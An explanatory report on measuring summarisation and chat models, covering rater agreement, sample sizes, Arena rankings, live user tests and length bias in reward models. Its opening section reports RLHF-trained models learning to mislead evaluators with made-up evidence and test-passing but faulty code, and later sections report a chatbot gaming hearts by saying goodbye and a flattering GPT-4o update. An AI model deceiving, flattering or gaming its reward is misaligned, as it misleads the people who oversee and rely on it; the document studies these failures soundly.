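Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training more directly by comparing the same models before and after it on two tasks with known answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for the kind of training described here.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer was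 correct and ten minutes to judge a program. They did not know which version of the model had produced the output, and they earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the researchers rewarded code that passed two very simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

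| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

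Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more correct. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase. People didn't make less effort either. They used the full three minutes for questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

After training, the question-answering model's wrong answers came with more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments. Before training, its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. Programs generated after training were harder to read, so people relied on running a few tests of their own, and faulty programs often passed them all. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the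 benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem.

The result for programs is the least surprising, because a model rewarded for passing simple tests learns to pass them. The results for questions are harder to dismiss, since both rewards came from ordinary human judgements. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

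None of these findings involved summaries. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read carefully in three minutes. The raters in 2020 read posts of at most 512 tokens and earned an hourly wage, so they had a much better chance of finding a false statement. The findings matter more for summaries of long reports or books, which a rater may have to judge without reading the whole source.

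### Did the 2020 models only learn to please their raters?

Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that it is "perilous" to use the same people to train a model and to evaluate it. A high win rate then shows that the model has learned those people's preferences, but not that the preferences are good ones. If the raters have a quirk, such as a liking for copied sentences, the model will learn to satisfy it and will score higher for doing so. The same objection applies to the 2020 project, whose raters supplied both the training comparisons and the final votes.

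The agreement rates are the best evidence against the concern that the policy learned to exploit quirks the raters shared. If it had, the raters should have agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as they seemed to in 2019. In the final evaluations, they agreed with each other and with the researchers at the same rate, 73%. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a gap of a few points, but there is no sign of a mismatch as large as the earlier one. The researchers also checked that the policies were not simply copying.

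The researchers taught the raters the task, and raters who disagreed with them too often lost their jobs. Agreement between the two groups therefore shows that the policies produced what the researchers wanted, but it would not reveal errors that both tend to overlook.

Stiennon and colleagues also point to news articles, where their 6.7B policy received an average rating of 5.25, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model of the same size. The policy had therefore learned more than tricks that work only on Reddit. But the project's own raters also gave these scores, so a quirk in their judgement could carry over from posts to articles along with the model's skill.

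On news articles, the raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, as the raters in 2019 had. This time the researchers read the cases with the largest differences, along with the raters' explanations, and generally agreed with the raters, because many of the references were poor. Some of the votes that looked like bad judgement in 2019 may therefore have been reasonable, at least for news.

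A stronger test would use raters who had supplied none of the training data and had time to check each statement against the source. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing between summaries. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst, but each can usually confirm the faults the other finds.

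## Why is it costly to have people, and especially live users, rank responses?

It costs money to hire raters who have time to check every statement against the source, as OpenAI did, but they can follow instructions and they read the texts that researchers choose. Developers can get judgements for free by entering their model on a public website where visitors vote between anonymous answers, or by running an experiment on the people who already use their product. However, these visitors and users judge only what interests them, and in a live product a bad answer can reach someone who relies on it.

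### How many comparisons does a test need?

The cost depends first on how many judgements the researchers need, and a small difference takes far more of them than a large one.

Researchers usually call a win rate significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. A better model can miss that mark through bad luck. The probability that it reaches the mark is the test's *power*, and a common target is 80%. Bad luck lowers a result by more than 0.84 standard errors only 20% of the time, so for 80% power the true win rate must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors above 50%. Near 50%, the standard error for n comparisons is about 0.5/√n. If d is the model's true lead over 50%, written as a fraction, then:

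n ≈ (2.8 × 0.5 / d)² = 1.96 / d²

(The 1.96 in this formula is 1.4 squared, and matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.) Halving the lead therefore quadruples the work:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Hours for one pair of models | Hours for ten checkpoints against one baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 195 | 13 | 130 |
| 55% | about 780 | 52 | 520 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 327 | 3,270 |

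The hours are based on an assumed four minutes for a rater to read a post and two summaries and choose between them. At that speed, the 65,000 or so comparisons in the 2020 training data would have taken about 4,300 hours, which fits the "thousands of labeler hours" that Stiennon and colleagues report. Developers often want to know which of several checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training, is best. Comparing ten checkpoints with each other instead of with one baseline would take 2,340 hours, at 52 hours for each of the 45 pairs.

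The table's figures are too low because they don't account for testing several checkpoints or for raters' mistakes. If none of the ten checkpoints differs from the baseline and the tests are independent, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly different. A stricter threshold of 0.5% per test keeps that chance near 5%, but raises the 780 comparisons to about 1,330. At the 16% rater error rate implied by the agreement figures from 2020, detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 1,700 comparisons.

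### When are fewer than 100 examples enough?

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) reached the much more encouraging conclusion that 50 articles are enough to establish which of two summarisers people prefer. They had readers rank summaries by three models, FlanT5, StableLM and GPT-4, for 100 articles from each of three news datasets. Then they repeatedly drew smaller samples from those articles and checked whether the same model still won.

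This agrees with the formula, because most of the gaps were very large. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, GPT-4 won 79% of its comparisons with each of the other models. A win rate 29 points above 50% takes only about 23 comparisons to detect.

The remaining pair on those articles was much closer, with StableLM beating FlanT5 54% of the time. Confirming a lead that small would take about 1,200 comparisons. Three readers judged each article, but even if all 300 votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from 48% to 60%. Shaib and colleagues report that no sample of 50 reversed the result for this pair, which is hard to reconcile with a 54% win rate, because some of the 1,000 random samples should fall below 50%. Every small sample also came from the same 100 articles, so we can't tell whether a different 100 would have favoured the same model. The researchers leave open how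 many articles it takes to measure the strength of a preference.

A team choosing between two very different models can often stop at 50 or 100 examples. Comparing two checkpoints from the same training run takes hundreds or thousands, because one probably leads the other by only a few points. The team could start with 100 and continue only if the result is close, but it should set its stopping rule in advance, because stopping at the first significant result makes false positives more common.

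Readers' preferences also depend on what the summary is for. Shaib and colleagues asked the same readers which summary they would prefer for monitoring the news for important world events, which best captured the main details, and which had the fewest unnecessary details. For two of the three pairs of models, at least one of these questions reversed the overall preference. A developer whose summaries serve several purposes may need a separate set of votes for each.

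### What do hired raters cost?

Shaib and colleagues paid seven professional proofreaders $325 each to read 100 articles and rank three summaries of each. The work took each proofreader 10 to 13 hours, and the researchers estimated the pay at roughly $25 to $30 an hour. At those rates, the 52 hours needed to detect a 55% win rate would cost $1,300 to $1,560, and evaluating ten checkpoints would cost up to $15,600. Doctors or lawyers judging summaries in their own field would presumably charge more.

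Besides paying wages, Stiennon and colleagues report spending a significant amount of their own time on keeping the quality high. They built a website for the comparisons and wrote separate instructions for Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers also spent paid hours on shared questions used to check agreement, and to save labour the researchers usually collected only one vote per pair. Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning also took a lot of computing, about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

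The researchers had a limited budget for evaluation, so they compared their policies mainly with their own supervised and untuned models, plus T5, and left out other published summarisers.

An untested model can do little harm with hired raters, because they know they are judging a model's output and don't act on it. But they see the source texts, which may be a problem if the texts are medical letters or company emails. Some of the Reddit posts were also offensive, even though the researchers had filtered out topics such as graphic sex and suicide.

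Raters can finish the comparisons quickly once they are recruited and trained, but that preparation takes longer. Ten trained people could complete 52 hours of comparisons in a working day, and the proofreaders typically spread their work over one to three days. Researchers can collect fewer human votes by adding judgements from a language model, but they still need some people to check that model.

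### Public blind voting

On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The site turns these votes into Bradley-Terry scores.

The visitors give their time, while investors and AI companies pay for the site. According to LMArena (2026), the company behind it, more than 5 million people use the site each month. The company sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by December 2025 these sales had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million. It works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks, so it has a financial interest in keeping them as customers.

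Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer who connects a model to the site through its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, and that 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%.

For a clear lead, the votes come in quickly, but the top models are often close. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings for the week of 5 October 2026, lists these scores with their margins of error:

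| Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 ± 9 | 4,892 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 8 | 6,272 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1504 ± 3 | 79,415 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 40,026 |

On this kind of scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The 18-point gap between first and second place corresponds to a win rate of only 52.6%, which would take about 2,900 direct comparisons to detect. The 3-point gap between second and third corresponds to 50.4%, which would take about 105,000. As IT之家 notes, readers should treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

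A high score is also weak evidence that a model summarises well. Visitors ask whatever they like, and nobody trains them or checks that they have read a long source before they vote. A developer who wants votes on 780 chosen posts can't get them from the general ranking.

### Can developers pick their best result?

Singh and colleagues accuse Arena of letting large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. They counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

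Choosing the best of several scores creates a bias even if the models are equally good. Every score contains some luck, and the highest of N scores probably belongs to a model that was lucky. In symbols, where ŝ is a model's measured score:

E[ max(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_N) ] > E[ ŝᵢ ]

To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

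Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer allowed to publish either score can choose the higher one.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these gains depend on how different the researchers assumed the versions to be, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

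A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for equally good models. Judging by the margins from October 2026, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equal models will on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 13 points. If the versions differ, the gain is larger, but part of it is real, because the developer has found a version that voters prefer.

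Even 11 points can change a ranking. In October 2026, the models in second to tenth place were within 13 points of each other.

Arena says its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, any developer can enter as many versions as the site has room for, and the bias fades as new votes come in. Previously, it published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing, so the first published score could rest on the same votes the developer had used to choose the model. Arena promised to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. With ten equally good models and 2,000 votes each, the best score would still be about 11 points too high.

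Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private models, and suggested a limit of about three private versions at a time. Arena replied that it publishes results only for models that the public can use. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised an earlier reply for the same omission, arguing that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the ranking and conceals how well they are really doing.

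Public voting kept growing despite the controversy. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report on the rankings of 21 August 2026, counts more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models in the text category. It adds that Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, and that in 2026 the site began to check the factual claims in answers and report the results separately. This is useful because people easily overlook false statements. A competing ranking, *SEAL Showdown*, had between about 7,400 and 23,800 votes for each model it listed in early 2026. It is run by Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI's raters in 2019.

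### Experiments on the users of a live product

A developer with a popular product can run an A/B test, which means randomly giving some users the old model and others the new one, then comparing how the two groups behave. This measures what real users do with their own texts, which neither hired raters nor website visitors can show.

In a live test, the developer pays to run two models at full scale, and its users bear the risk of the new model's mistakes. If the new model invents a deadline in the summary of an email, a user may act on it. A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had done well in small user tests but turned out to flatter people.

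Most users don't say what they think of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with Meta's chatbot, whose users can mark an answer with a heart but do so for only about 0.1% of answers. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the reward model no weight in the first, a small weight in the second and a larger weight in the third. Each version then answered about a million prompts from users.

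| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Increase (95% interval) | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 2.8% |

Even with a million prompts per version, the smaller increase was only just significant. The researchers would have needed about 1.75 million prompts per version for 80% power to detect a change of that size. Their calculation also treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

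A hired rater who compares two summaries of the same post provides information every time, while a live user normally sees only one summary and gives it a heart once in 1,000 times. Showing users both summaries would give more information per vote, but it would interrupt people who only wanted one.

### What does a user's reaction measure?

The few people who do react are not a random sample, and they may be reacting to something other than quality. On Meta's chatbot, hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so an accurate summary of a tax letter might never get one. People also often gave hearts when saying goodbye, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained hardest for hearts learned to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Its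 helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 16%.

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, found similar problems on eBay, where users could give one to five stars to Spanish translations of English product titles. The researchers collected 148,000 ratings and asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the same translations. The two sets of ratings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. For example, users gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average.

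The users may have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase instead of the translation. But the experts hardly agreed with each other either, so some of the mismatch could come from how hard it is to rate a string of keywords. A training experiment gives stronger evidence against the star ratings. When the researchers used the ratings directly as a reward, the model translated no better than one trained on randomly shuffled ratings, and neither improved on the original model.

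Clicks were more useful, although a person may click on a product because it is cheap. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore rewarded translations that used the same words the user had typed into the search box before clicking, rather than counting the click itself as a vote for the translation. The share of matching words rose to 68%, compared with 63% for a model trained on the same translations without this reward. The two models scored almost equally on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The model learned from the clicks which words shoppers use, but there is little sign that its translations improved in other ways.

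Using such data also raises privacy questions. Each example for Meta's reward model included up to ten turns of a real conversation, and the researchers read some of the conversations that had received hearts. In the published examples, they replaced the users' messages with descriptions such as "User expresses gratefulness". People often ask for summaries of private documents, which may contain information about others who never agreed to take part.

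Finally, measuring whether a new model brings users back takes time, because a developer would have to wait two weeks after the last person joined the test. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later.

### Can a developer predict the result of a live test?

Han and colleagues also tried to predict live results without exposing anyone to a new model. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, and used their reward model to score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta had measured in live tests.

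With only ten versions, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end would make the score useful for rejecting bad candidates early. The score predicts hearts, though, and Han and colleagues warn that it mainly reflects a positive tone. They recommend using it alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They also found that slow outcomes, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict. Only developers who already have a large product can use the method, since Meta needed 100,000 answers with hearts to train the reward model and ten past live tests to check it.

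## What does a reward score say about a summary?

The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained in 2020 predicts which of two summaries a rater will choose, so a score from it means little without a second score to compare it with. Meta's reward model instead predicted how users would react to a single answer.

### Training fixes only the gap between two scores

Each training example contains a post x, the summary y₁ that the rater chose and the summary y₀ that the rater rejected. Training adjusts the reward model r to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

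loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between two summaries' scores into a predicted probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 62% when the gap is 0.5, and 95% when it is 3. The loss is small if the rater's choice had a high predicted probability. With a gap of 0.5, the loss is 0.47 if the rater chose the higher-scoring summary and 0.97 if the rater chose the other one. With a gap of 3, choosing the lower-scoring summary gives a loss of 3.05, so training produces large gaps only where raters almost always agree.

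Both scores in the formula are for summaries of the same post, and the loss depends only on the difference between them. If the reward model added 10 points to the score of every summary of one post, the loss would stay the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a shift that can differ between prompts, which here are posts. A summary that scores 2 is not necessarily better than a summary of a different post that scores 1. The shifts are probably modest in practice, because one network scores all the posts, but nothing in the training corrects them.

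Stiennon and colleagues scored the reference summaries they had removed from their dataset, for example because of their length, and found them more than 0.5 points worse on average than the ones they had kept. They took this to mean odds of about 1.6 to one against the removed summaries. But the two groups came from different posts, so the conclusion depends on the shifts in score between posts averaging out.

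Researchers can avoid this problem by having both models summarise the same posts, since the shift then cancels out in every gap.

The zero point is also arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set the reference summaries' average to 0, but an average of 100 would have given the same predictions. With the average at 0, a policy's average score on similar posts is its average lead over the references. A positive score for one summary doesn't show that it is better than the reference for its post, because that reference may have scored higher.

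### Why can't we compare scores from two reward models?

Two reward models can differ in scale as well as in zero point. Suppose one summary is plainly better than another, but raters choose the worse one in 16% of votes, the error rate implied by the agreement figures from 2020. An ideal reward model trained on those votes would score the better summary 1.7 higher, which corresponds to its 84% share of the votes. If more careful raters made mistakes in only 5% of votes, the gap between the same two summaries would be 2.9.

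The scale of the scores also affects training. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of summaries identically and still produce different policies.

The scores also depend on which texts the raters compared. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model implicitly compares each text with those it was trained on, so even with unlimited data its scores depend on the policy that wrote the training texts.

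Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the choice of training comparisons can change which qualities a reward score tracks. They trained reward models of the same design on different sets of 2,000 comparisons from the 2020 data, then checked the scores against experts' ratings of news summaries. When raters had mostly agreed on the training comparisons, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.51 with relevance, meaning coverage of the important points. With a mixture of agreed and disputed comparisons, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.74. The simplest version of ROUGE reached 0.53 for consistency, higher than the second reward model.

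Gehrmann adds that many reward models also reflect their developer's policies, such as which requests a model should refuse. He considers such reward models impossible to compare with one another.

### When does the average score mislead?

Even with one reward model and the same posts, an average can give the wrong impression. Suppose a model's summaries score 3 points higher than the baseline's on four posts and 0.5 points lower on six. Its average lead is (4 × 3 − 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.9 points. There are three ways to turn these scores into a percentage:

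| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the gaps and convert the result as if it came from one pair | 71% |
| Convert each gap into a probability, then average the ten probabilities | 61% |
| Count the posts on which the model has the higher score | 40% |

The second method estimates the win rate. On each of the four good posts, about 95% of raters would choose the model's summary, and on each of the other six about 38% would, which averages to 61%. The 40% is the share of posts on which most raters would prefer the model, which may also be useful, but the 71% doesn't describe anything raters would do.

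The first method goes wrong because a summary can't win more than 100% of its votes. If the four large leads grew from 3 points to 6, the average lead would more than double, to 2.1, but the predicted win rate would rise only from 61% to 63%. A model can even have the higher average score and be predicted to lose most of the votes. If it leads by 10 points on one post and trails by 0.5 on nine, its average lead is 0.55 but its predicted win rate is 44%. Munos and colleagues make the same point about training, where the policy with the highest average score isn't necessarily the one most likely to win.

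The second method works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate. To check them, researchers can collect the pairs for which the reward model predicts about a 70% chance that raters will prefer the higher-scoring summary, and see whether raters chose it about 70% of the time.

### How often does the reward model agree with raters?

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries written by the same model. If one summary came from a strong model and the other from a weak one, a reward model could do well just by identifying which model wrote each summary.

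The table shows how often each method picked the same summary as a single rater, with standard errors. The first column of figures shows how often two raters agreed.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Another rater | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model | ROUGE | Choosing the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 57.7% ± 1.3 | 54.4% ± 1.3 |
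| 6.7B supervised | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 56.9% ± 0.6 |
| 6.7B preference-trained | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |

The larger reward model agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, it matched the researchers' own choices 78.0% of the time, compared with 77.7% for raters. On summaries from the preference-trained model, ROUGE agreed with human choices less often than a rule of always choosing the longer summary.

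A reward model can match a rater more often than a second rater does. If raters split 80 to 20 on every pair, two of them would agree about 68% of the time, but a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would match a rater 80% of the time. The split varies across real pairs, so the true limit is lower. On pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, the majority choice of at least three raters matched another rater 74.4% of the time. The reward model's 70.8% could therefore probably rise by between 4 and 10 percentage points.

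Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The larger model matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time on news articles, which it had never seen in training, while raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

A reward model can be as accurate as one rater on a single pair of summaries and still be much worse than raters at comparing two summarisation models. Raters' careless mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of posts. A reward model that gives too many points for some feature, such as length, makes the same mistake on every post, so scoring more posts will not correct it.

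### Why are close pairs harder for everyone?

Raters, the two reward models and ROUGE all had their lowest agreement on pairs from the preference-trained model. One likely reason is that its summaries were more alike in quality.

Gooding and Mansoor give two examples from the 2020 data, each with 22 votes. In the first, both summaries ask whether to spend a road trip across the US revisiting childhood places or seeing new ones, and one also asks for the best route. The votes split 11 to 11. In the second, the writer is dating a married man who is separated but still lives with his wife. All 22 raters chose the summary that explains this clearly and adds that her friends don't support her. The other summary leaves out the separation and contains the baffling sentence "This is not what friends see when they look at me."

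Under the formula for converting gaps, a gap of 2 means that 88% of raters prefer the better summary, two raters agree 79% of the time, and a perfect reward model matches a rater 88% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the raters judge just as well as before, two raters agree only 53% of the time and a perfect reward model matches a rater 62% of the time.

When a developer compares two late checkpoints, most of the paired summaries are close in quality, so an accuracy figure from easier pairs will be too optimistic. Leaving close pairs out of the training data doesn't solve this. Gooding and Mansoor found that reward models were most accurate when trained on a mixture of disputed and agreed comparisons, rather than on agreed ones alone, and clearly least accurate when trained only on the most disputed ones.

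### What does the reward model notice, and what does it miss?

Agreement rates don't show which mistakes a reward model makes. To find out, Stiennon and colleagues made pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be better for a known reason, and checked which one the model scored higher.

The 6.7B reward model did well when the change altered the meaning. It scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles reversed in 97% of cases. It also scored a post's own title above that of another post from the same forum 97% of the time. For the first three sentences of a post, it scored the original order above a shuffled one 76% of the time.

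Small corrections also changed the score. In a summary about a girl the writer hadn't seen for four years, a rater corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her". This raised the score by 0.64, which means the reward model predicts that 65% of raters would prefer the corrected version. That is a modest majority given that the original summary said the opposite of the truth, perhaps because some raters overlook such errors.

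Other tests revealed odd mistakes:

- **Repeated titles.** Writing a post's title twice adds no information, but the 6.7B reward model gave the repeated title a higher score than the single one in 42% of cases. The smaller reward model did so in only 15%.
- **Unneeded requests for advice.** On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The smaller reward model gave the altered version a higher score in 66% of cases, and the larger one in 25%. Many posts in the training data ask for advice, so the reward models may have learned that good summaries often end this way.
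- **Random sentences.** Three sentences picked at random from a post scored higher than the reference summary in about 40% of cases with the larger reward model and 30% with the smaller one.

The larger reward model was better on most of these tests, but worse on repeated titles and random sentences. A developer who switches to a more accurate reward model should therefore repeat the tests.

Few real summaries contain such crude faults, so the rates don't measure how often the reward model misjudges normal outputs. But they show which faults a policy might learn without lowering its reward score.

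### Does the 2020 reward model favour long summaries?

The clearest evidence comes from a test in which raters made small edits to improve existing summaries. Other raters then compared the two versions without knowing which was edited.

| Effect of the edit on length | Raters who chose the edited version | Edited version scored higher (6.7B reward model) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
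| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The reward model preferred the improved summary as often as people did when the edit made it longer, but 10 percentage points less often when the edit made it shorter. The main text of the paper gives slightly different figures for shorter edits, 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. People judged the same pairs, so the gap can't be explained just by the shorter edits being less useful.

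Ordinary pairs are less conclusive evidence that the reward model is biased towards longer summaries. When the 6.7B supervised model wrote both summaries, the longer one had the higher reward score in 60.3% of pairs, but raters chose it in only 56.9%. Raters' random mistakes pull their figure towards 50%, and the reward model has no such randomness. The raters' agreement rate on these pairs implies that about 18% of votes are mistakes. Correcting for them raises the raters' figure to about 61%, which would explain the whole difference.

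The reward model seems to have overvalued length in some cases, especially when a good edit removed words. The project's 48-token limit restricted how much a policy could gain by writing longer summaries.

### Longer answers and higher rewards

In tasks without a tight length limit, length can account for most of a rise in the reward score. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models and policies on three datasets, none of which involved summaries: answers to general questions with human votes, answers to technical questions with votes from a website, and conversations with automatically generated preferences.

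For each prompt, the researchers compared the lengths and scores of eight outputs. The correlation between length and score was 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversations. They then grouped the outputs by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the score rose after training within each group, where large changes in length can't explain a rise.

| Dataset | Average length, before and after training | Rise in average score | Share of the rise not due to length |
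|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 tokens | 0.82 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 tokens | 0.89 | 53% |
| Conversations | 59 → 94 tokens | 0.94 | 27% |

The 2% is uncertain because the outputs from before and after training overlapped little in length. The share was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the outputs shorter. Even so, a developer who saw only the rise of 0.82 would have greatly overestimated how much the outputs had improved in ways other than length.

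Singhal and colleagues also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding them only for approaching a target length. These policies beat the supervised model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons judged by language models, while policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges' own preference for length may explain part of this result but not all of it, because choosing the longest of eight supervised outputs produced even longer answers to general questions than the length reward did, yet won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped by stopping the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so that it had to add detail to make them longer.

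Human votes accounted for only a small part of the reward model's bias towards longer answers. In the data on general questions, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But the model made little progress on most of the comparisons, and those it learned most confidently were mainly ones where people had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

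This makes the bias hard to remove by changing the data. For general questions, the researchers balanced the comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. For conversations, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. The researchers had more success adding examples in which the raters' rejected answer counted as better than an answer to a different question. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy.

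A developer can use the grouping method on any reward score, including one for summaries. If a new checkpoint scores higher only because its summaries are longer, its lead will mostly disappear when the developer compares summaries of similar length.

### Do newer reward models still have this bias?

Some reward models favour longer answers, and others now favour shorter ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) still lists length, along with paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, among the features that reward models often score highly regardless of how helpful the answer is.

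*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a solution can be made longer without making its answer less correct. For each problem, the researchers generated a wrong solution of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, then had a language model expand the correct one to about 477. The table shows how often the correct solution scored higher than the wrong one.

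| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older reward model couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, and its 84% came almost entirely from a preference for long text. The four newer ones were much more accurate, but all of them did worse when the correct solution was long. Their developers had chosen training data to reduce the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Marking down padding can be reasonable, but not so heavily that a wrong solution scores higher than a correct one.

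For the adjustment in the last column, Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of long and short correct solutions. They then removed that component from the representation of every new text before the reward model scored it. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models.

On ordinary prompts, length now seems to matter much less than it did in 2023. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each prompt, the absolute correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 across the five reward models, and the adjustment lowered it to 0.04. The comparison is rough because Singhal and colleagues used different prompts and models. Neither group tested summaries, so a developer who relies on a newer reward model to score summaries should repeat the 2020 test with edits that make a summary both better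 and shorter.

The newer reward models have other biases. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the five reward models scored it above a wrong answer about 23 percentage points less often on average. Scores were also weakly related to how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. This could distort a comparison between a developer's model and a rival's, because one may write more like those models.

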